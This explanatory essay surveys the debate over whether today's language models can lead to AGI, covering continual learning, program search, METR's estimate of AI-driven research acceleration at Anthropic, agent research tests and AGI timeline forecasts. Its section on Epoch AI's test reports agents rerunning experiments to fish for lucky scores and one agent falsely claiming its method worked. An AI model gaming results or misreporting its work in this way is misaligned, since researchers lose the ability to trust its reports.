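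error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

The encoder can leave out unpredictable details. Developers have to prevent it from giving every scene the same numbers, which would make prediction trivial. They often do this by using a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder to produce the prediction targets. To plan, the system predicts the results of many possible action sequences, takes the first action of the sequence that ends closest to the goal, and then plans again.

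Meta tested this in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which LeCun co-wrote. The model trained on more than a million hours of video without action labels, then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could control arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. It needed pictures of the goal and took about 16 seconds to plan each action. Sixty-two hours is very little robot data, so the result supports LeCun on sample efficiency. But the model learned nothing from its failures, because its weights stayed fixed while the robot worked.

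### Chollet: searching for programs

Chollet thinks a system should learn a new task by finding a short program that explains the examples. Given three pairs of puzzle grids, it would look for a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A correct program works on every similar puzzle, so a few examples can be enough. The system could also retain what it learns by storing useful programs in a library and combining them later without disturbing the old ones.

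The obstacle is the number of possible programs. With 100 basic operations, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, six-step programs. Chollet proposes having a neural network suggest which operations look promising. If it narrows each step to five operations, only 15,625 programs remain. He co-founded the company Ndea in 2025 to pursue this combination of neural networks and program search.

Other researchers have had success using language models to guide program search. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle in Chollet's first ARC test and solved 50% of a public set. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) repeatedly has language models modify programs and keeps those that score best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method required. Both systems need examples or a scoring program to identify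 which programs work, and few office tasks come with either. These results also suggest that program search may become part of language-model systems instead of replacing them.

### A difference of kind or of degree

Several people who built today's models think something important is missing. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on its first reasoning models and has since left, argues that models with fixed weights will never be AGI, according to Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026). daily.dev's *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to AGI*, a summary of posts from September 2026 by Schulman, who led the work that turned language models into ChatGPT, reports his view that improving a model's conversational skill doesn't produce general intelligence. His view counts against training for chat alone, which developers have already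 moved beyond.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Schulman describes a cycle in which people greet each new model as AGI, but then "it starts to feel dumb after a month or so". He blames the models' weak judgement and inability to check their own work well enough. A lack of learning may also contribute, since a fixed model doesn't improve over its first month as a new colleague would. Schulman still thinks AI may surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in three or four years.

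Models stay fixed between prompts because of how companies release them, not because neural networks can't keep changing. An article from the University of Sydney calls a model "just a static mathematical object" between prompts, but that doesn't show a difference in kind from people, who learn continuously by acting. Cursor's models change several times a day, and the experiments at Meta and MIT changed weights to store particular facts. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* goes too far in saying that language models have made "no progress" on continual learning or data efficiency. Reducing the loss of old knowledge from 89% to 11% is progress on continual learning, and better scores on unfamiliar games with few actions are progress on a form of data efficiency.

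In a reply to Patel that Mowshowitz quotes, Greenblatt says he thinks the gap is "more like quantitative than qualitative". In his view, people learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each result, but they are improving at both. His view fits the evidence that researchers have already reduced forgetting with better methods.

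It fits the evidence on sample efficiency less well. If the scaling formula is right, larger models of the present kind will never learn from text as efficiently as people do. The gap is a ratio, so it is still a difference of degree, but closing it would probably take a new training method. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* says sample efficiency is probably "a crude label for a complex tangle of capabilities", so progress on one kind of learning may not carry over to another.

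The claims handler can turn a single remark from his supervisor into a habit that lasts for years. None of the experiments so far has come close to producing that kind of learning across a whole job.

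## Whether gradual improvement can add up to it

If language models lack something that AGI requires, small improvements might still lead to AGI by either of two routes. The models' weaknesses might keep shrinking until none of them matters. Or the models might never become AGI themselves, but do enough AI research to find a different method that works. The second route could succeed even if LeCun and Sutton are right that language models are a dead end, because a model that can't become AGI can still help with research. Both routes concern whether present methods can lead to AGI, not whether any software could be AGI.

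### The direct way

The argument for the direct way runs:

1. Language models already have, to some degree, every ability that AGI requires.
2. Each of these abilities improves as developers train better models.
3. The improvement will continue until the models match people at all of them.
4. Therefore a sufficiently improved language model will be AGI.

Known weaknesses have often shrunk faster than experts expected. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey about a test of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though on only 15 problems.

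Small improvements in reliability at each step can also have large effects on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. An agent can therefore seem incapable of long tasks until shortly before it becomes good at them.

Progress on office work is harder to judge. In February, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the best models averaged 65% on a larger collection of the group's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two sets of tasks differ, so the results don't give a rate of improvement. The average also doesn't show whether the missing third is only polish or something the work needs to be usable.

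The main objection is that scaling may not produce an ability that a model lacks entirely. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 overall on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage. If an ability is absent rather than weak, the first premise is false, regardless of the trend in the other abilities.

A defender of gradual improvement can answer that developers improve their methods as well as enlarge their models. Developers might retrain more often, reduce forgetting and give agents better notes, until a model learns well enough on the job. If learning on the job required a new learning rule, the direct way would have failed, even if the new system still contained a language model.

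### What more computing power buys

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate how fast the inputs to AI are growing. They combine three trends into "effective computing power", which counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | 8 times |
| More spending on hardware | 2.5 times | 98 times |
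| More efficient algorithms | 3 times | 243 times |
| All three together | 11.25 times | about 180,000 times |

They round the yearly figure down to 10 and warn that it could be much too high or too low, because errors in the three factors multiply. They cite another estimate that the gain from algorithms alone is about sixfold a year.

Ability could grow much more slowly than computing power. In the formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, a tenfold increase in training computation removes only about 30% of the loss that a better model could avoid. A thousandfold increase would still leave about 35% of the avoidable loss. The formula also doesn't specify what a model with a lower loss will be able to do. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effective computing power, tenfold growth in that power every year produces only linear progress. Progress would be exponential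 if ability grew in proportion to computing power. Genewein and colleagues think that either is possible, or anything in between.

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less computation a new algorithm needs to reach a result that an old one already reached. A threefold gain therefore means that a known ability takes a third as much computation, which is no evidence that an absent ability will appear.

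Lower costs matter even if AI systems gain no new abilities. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms will cut the cost of running a given AI task by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. A company could then afford vast numbers of AI research assistants, which the indirect way requires.

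### The indirect way

The indirect argument also has several premises:

1. Some program has the ability that language models lack, and research can find it.
2. Language models can do much of this research without having the ability themselves.
3. Their help will be enough to bring about the discovery.
4. Therefore improving language models will lead to AGI, even if the AGI is not a language model.

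One objection is that research may require an ability the models lack, which is learning from long experience with a problem. Someone who works on a problem for months learns which experiments are worth running and which results look suspicious. A model that can't learn this way might run thousands of experiments without getting any better at choosing them.

One reply is that people can supply the judgement while AI does the rest. Anthropic argues, in The Decoder's summary, that new paradigms such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental work of the kind Claude now does well. Anthropic therefore expects research to accelerate even if Claude never develops good taste in research problems, though the company admits it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could produce such taste.

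This reply is a stronger argument for faster progress than for AGI. If the missing ability requires a new paradigm, incremental work won't produce it, however fast that work goes. Human researchers would still have to think of the new idea, though AI could help them test far more candidates.

### How much faster progress has become

The most detailed evidence on the second premise is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

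The main measure in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

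Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up competitors. The unreleased models matter a great deal because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, with public models alone one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

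Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from figures in a private version of the same document that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

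In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work Claude led. The result also depends on what one counts. In June, The Decoder reported Anthropic's view that people were making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

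The amount of code is a worse measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI can write long programs that do little, or useful programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview the following month, however, Koray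 Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in recent gains.

### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Its reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

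If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose extra computing power and better software used to contribute equally to progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

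Better software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much at the start of the acceleration, and suggests about ten times by now, because researchers use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

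Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this gives AI too much credit. He uses a similar model:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

A company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. If Anthropic tripled both its research labour and its computing power, software progress would triple, but the extra labour alone would have raised it only 1.8-fold, which is about 41% of the total increase. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half. Part of the disagreement is about whether to credit AI with the gains from the extra computing power, since on his account the company would have bought it because AI had made it more useful.

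The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation that may not involve help from AI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from the same method a year later.

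This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, whose earlier acceleration is already part of the baseline. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found in April that reasoning models drove the acceleration on three of the four measures it studied. But METR's staff saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and they still thought AI was the main cause. Future results should help decide between the explanations, because a new training method would raise the rate of progress once, while growing help from AI could keep raising it.

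### Research that agents did alone

Agents working by themselves have done much worse in tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method. The researchers chose a recent human invention that neither model had seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to improve on a strong existing method.

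Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal training times, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied the useful parts from earlier work. Fable's method did not improve performance, although Fable claimed that it did.

Both agents reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance, and their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A research team would therefore have to check everything such an agent produced, and would lose much of the time the agent saved.

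Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had evidently learned about the human method in training but still didn't match it. Having the idea and carrying it out well were therefore both obstacles. The test covers only one invention, so it can't show how often agents would succeed across AI research.

That test at least had a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data a model receives have changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 each for using the model and further credit for GPUs to write papers good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6. One got a 2 and the other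 a 1, both clear rejections.

The two agents did all the engineering without human help, including repairing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and surveying the literature. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but they abandoned them after small, weak tests and wrote papers based on negative results. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the authors later criticised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent.

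Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw mostly the same failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company limits what it can do in frontier AI research. Those limits may also have lowered Fable 5's result in Epoch AI's test.

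Agents have done better when the task was narrower. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model after pretraining, saving researchers several weeks. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents look for ways to train a small language model faster. The agents produced no fundamentally new method, and their successful changes all resembled published ones.

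### How the findings fit together

METR measured how fast a company improves when people and AI work together, while Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested agents alone. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. So a company can progress twice as fast even if none of its agents could write a good paper alone.

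Suppose researchers spend half their time on coding and running experiments, and half on deciding what to try. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast, a project takes 55% as long as before, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast. Similarly, AI could write most of Google DeepMind's code without noticeably speeding up the company's progress, if decisions or computing power were holding it back.

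By the same arithmetic, Cotra's tenfold speed-up of researchers is possible only if the work that AI doesn't speed up used to take less than a tenth of their time. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were worst at choosing good data and recognising that an approach had failed. Either researchers spend very little time on such decisions, even with AI's advice, or AI has contributed less than Cotra infers.

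The evidence therefore supports the premise that language models can do much of the work of AI research, but offers little support for the idea that they can find a new kind of learner by themselves. A long research project requires learning from repeated attempts, and in another experiment that Kirgis and colleagues cite, three leading models kept notes on a complex board game but were no better at it after 30 attempts.

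The indirect way would be easier if developers could score the missing ability. For continual learning they partly can, by measuring what a model retains and forgets. Agents could then search for better methods as they now search for faster code. But a score is not enough. In Epoch AI's test, experiments were slow and noisy, so a lucky result could be mistaken for progress, whereas a proof checker gives an exact answer. AI reviewers might supply a reward for good research judgement, but Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether their reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected anything.

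### Whether the acceleration can continue

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. This cycle speeds up or slows down depending on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose each improvement makes research 20% faster but makes the next improvement take 30% more work. The intervals between improvements then grow by about 8% each time. If the next improvement takes only 10% more work, the intervals shrink by about 8% instead. If the first interval were one month, infinitely many improvements would then fit into a year.

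No physical system could do that, so something would have to slow the cycle. Genewein and colleagues expect such growth to level off in practice but say nobody knows when. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Cotra points out that even keeping up the present pace takes more and more help from AI, because the remaining ideas get harder while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before.

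## When it might arrive

People who put a date on AGI usually extend a trend, build a model of AI research or rely on expert judgement. Most of their dates are based on the assumption that present methods will be enough, or that present AI will help to find better ones. The dates also refer to different milestones, from automated programming to outperforming the best experts at everything, so a date is hard to interpret unless the milestone is stated.

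### Extending the time horizon

The simplest method is to extend METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a given success rate. If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be:

H = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ d)

Solving for t gives the wait until the horizon reaches a chosen length:

t = d × log₂(H ÷ H₀)

The latest value is about one working week, or 40 hours, which Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. A working month is about 167 hours. That is log₂(167 ÷ 40), or 2.06, doublings away, which takes about seven months at the reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives slower paces: 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 196 days (6.4 months) for the whole series, which starts in 2019. The three paces lead to these dates:

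| Horizon | Doublings needed | One every 3.6 months | One every 4.3 months | One every 6.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | April 2027 | May 2027 | October 2027 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | May 2028 | September 2028 | September 2029 |

The dates depend more on the doubling time than on the starting value. If the starting value were 17 or 92 hours instead of 40, the limits of the range ErnestScribbler considers possible, the dates in the fastest column would move by about four months. The choice of doubling time moves the date for a year-long task by 16 months.

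Growth could also slow. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential too. Part of the speed since 2023 may also come from the easy stretch between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks that Nguyen and Fithian identified, which models crossed in about 2023 and 2024. However, growth has not slowed since then. Results rose from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to 40 hours, which is 4.1 doublings in 13 months, although METR used different sets of tasks for the two models.

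The dates also depend on the success rate required. If the 40 hours is a 50% horizon, the 99% horizon may be only about 35 minutes. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the others. If so, agents would complete month-long tasks 99% of the time by early 2029 at the fastest pace and early 2031 at the slowest.

Even then, they might not be able to do a month of anyone's job, because METR's tasks are cleaner than real work and mostly concern software. METR found similar growth in other fields, but from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Closing a thousandfold gap would take about ten doublings, or three years at the fastest pace and more than five at the slowest.

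Horizons can differ greatly within software too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AIs will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, it predicts a horizon of hours or days.

Time horizons are much shorter on real work inside AI companies. Naam, for example, calculated an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI. Reaching a working month from there would take 9.3 doublings, which would happen by mid-2029 at the fastest pace and late 2031 at the slowest. Naam thinks growth on these tasks was far slower between June and October than METR's trend implies, which would make the dates even later. However, four months is a short time to measure a trend, and his critics have suggested that some of the tasks may have been impossible for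 any worker.

Extending the trend therefore gives a date when AI could do long, checkable software tasks. To forecast AGI under OpenAI's charter, or any other definition that covers most kinds of work, a forecaster must also assume how far AI lags behind on the other kinds.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its writers thought this was the most likely course of events, though their median date was later, because progress can be delayed by decades but can't speed up by more than a few years.

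The group forecasts three milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

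TED-AI is the closest of these to AGI, and it is a far higher standard than Legg's minimal AGI.

The model works roughly as follows:

1. It projects the growth of effective computing power.
2. It sets the amount of effective computing power that an Automated Coder will need.
3. As AI gets better at coding and at choosing experiments, research speeds up, and effective computing power grows faster.
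4. The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and count how often each milestone arrives by each date.

Step 2 is the hardest, because nobody knows how capable an Automated Coder has to be. The group originally used METR's time horizon, but couldn't say which horizon would be long enough, or whether any would. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two alternatives in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026): AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

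Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 must then double 4.25 times, from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Estimates of the present uplift vary widely. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put it at about 4 in an April survey. With the same doubling time, a present uplift of 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and 4 would move it to September 2027.

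The forecasters combine the three methods with their own judgement, and their medians for the Automated Coder moved a long way during 2026:

| Forecaster | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Halstead | Not given | Not given | January 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its forecasts earlier, partly because of new measurements and partly because of changes of opinion. Recent models had kept to METR's fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling every four months, that second change alone makes his Automated Coder date about six months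 earlier. The medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

The group's forecasts have also moved later. Lifland's median for TED-AI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. The August ranges were very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

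### The November forecast

The biggest change came after METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. All the forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

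Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that Anthropic's employees report gives the middle of 2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the full model and is the median of the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates became later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the remaining runs than in most of the original selection.

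Most of the methods depend on recent progress at Anthropic, so they are not fully independent. Selecting runs that were very unlikely under the model is also risky. If the model was wrong for a reason outside its assumptions, the runs that happen to match the new figure may still give bad predictions. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly, may have made errors and don't yet know why the model was wrong.

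The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. If AI caused less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, its effect was at most about 1.5. METR's estimate of the overall acceleration also falls from 2 to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. If these lower figures are right, there is much less reason to move the date, though even they are higher than the model's usual prediction.

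The group also compares its scenario with events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which would put the jump from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They raised the figure to 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. In November they calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario, even though overall progress had been behind it. Both findings can be true if AI is helping more than expected while other inputs, such as computing power, are growing more slowly.

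### Surveys of experts

Larger groups of experts give much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the eighth wave of a regular survey called LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this if it happened. A system counted as AGI if it was commercially available and met two conditions:

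- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their conditional chances gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

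The word "every" makes this definition very demanding. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would not meet it if it couldn't do most of a film editor's job. The wording also pushes the arrival date back by the time it takes to convince half of a panel. A footnote in the Institute's post describes the threshold differently, as beating the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so it is harder to know which standard the panelists had in mind.

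The panel also expected slow progress on a milestone that is much easier to define. The median expert thought AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. During the survey, METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Eight hours was then 1.4 doublings away, which would take less than nine months even at METR's slowest rate. The experts' late date for AGI therefore reflects both a high standard for AGI and doubt that the trend would continue.

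The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of full automation of every occupation only by 2116. Since an occupation is largely a set of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents don't have a settled forecast. In the next survey, in December 2024, researchers estimated that AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematical problem in about 2054.

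In another survey, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Someone could give that answer and still expect a new method to produce AGI within ten years, as Sutton's stated range allows, although the survey is often cited as evidence that AGI is far off or even impossible. The survey also predates the models and results of 2026, and the phrase "current approaches" doesn't make clear how much a method can change before it counts as new.

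### Two founders of DeepMind

On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%. He had said 50% by 2028 in an earlier interview, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would mean between 2030 and 2033 if minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027.

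Legg also proposed a two-stage test. A system would first have to pass tests of all the cognitive tasks that people typically do. Teams of people with full access to the system's details would then search for weaknesses for months, and would have to find none. This is stricter than "typical human" suggests, because for almost any person, a determined team could find something that person can't do. An obvious weakness to look for would be an inability to learn on the job and retain what was learned.

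In October 2026, Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, by late 2028 or 2029. His definition of AGI resembles what Legg calls full AGI, so he is somewhat more optimistic than Legg, even though his date is later. Both men have worked on AI for decades and can see unreleased models, but they also co-founded a company that sells AI.

### How earlier forecasts did

No forecast of AGI from recent years can be scored yet, but forecasts of benchmarks and revenue can. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's estimate, events that the leaders expected within six months took between six and 18. These are some of his comparisons:

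| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
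| Work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company ("AI 2027") | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the older one. He also misjudged how scores grow. A steady trend of this kind that takes a score from 2% to 4% will later take it from 10% to 20%, not 12%.

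Careful forecasters made similar mistakes over shorter periods. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March she considered her forecast much too conservative, and by September Astra's time horizon was about 40 hours.

The largest error was in mathematics. In the autumn of 2026, AI produced proofs for two of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis (the second with a mathematician's guidance). The researchers surveyed in 2024 had not expected AI to solve problems of this kind until 2054. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

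This record is a good reason to distrust slow forecasts about benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about AGI. Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that a program can score, which are also the tasks on which reinforcement learning works best. If AI is improving faster at those tasks than at the rest of human work, a forecaster could have badly underestimated progress on FrontierMath and still be right about AGI. The same few models also produced most of the results in Todd's comparisons, so several misses in the same direction count for less than independent misses would.

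The forecasts that depended on the wider economy did better. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may even prove too optimistic.

### Reasons to expect later dates

The main technical reason is that an important idea may be missing. If lasting, efficient learning from experience requires a new method, a smooth trend in benchmark scores doesn't help predict when someone will find it. Forecasters can only guess from history, in which ideas as important as the transformer have come years apart. The AI Futures Project answers that automated researchers will find the missing ideas. That depends on AI acquiring good research taste, and Newsroom America reports that the models METR tested did worse than people at scoring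 philosophical arguments, another task that calls for judgement.

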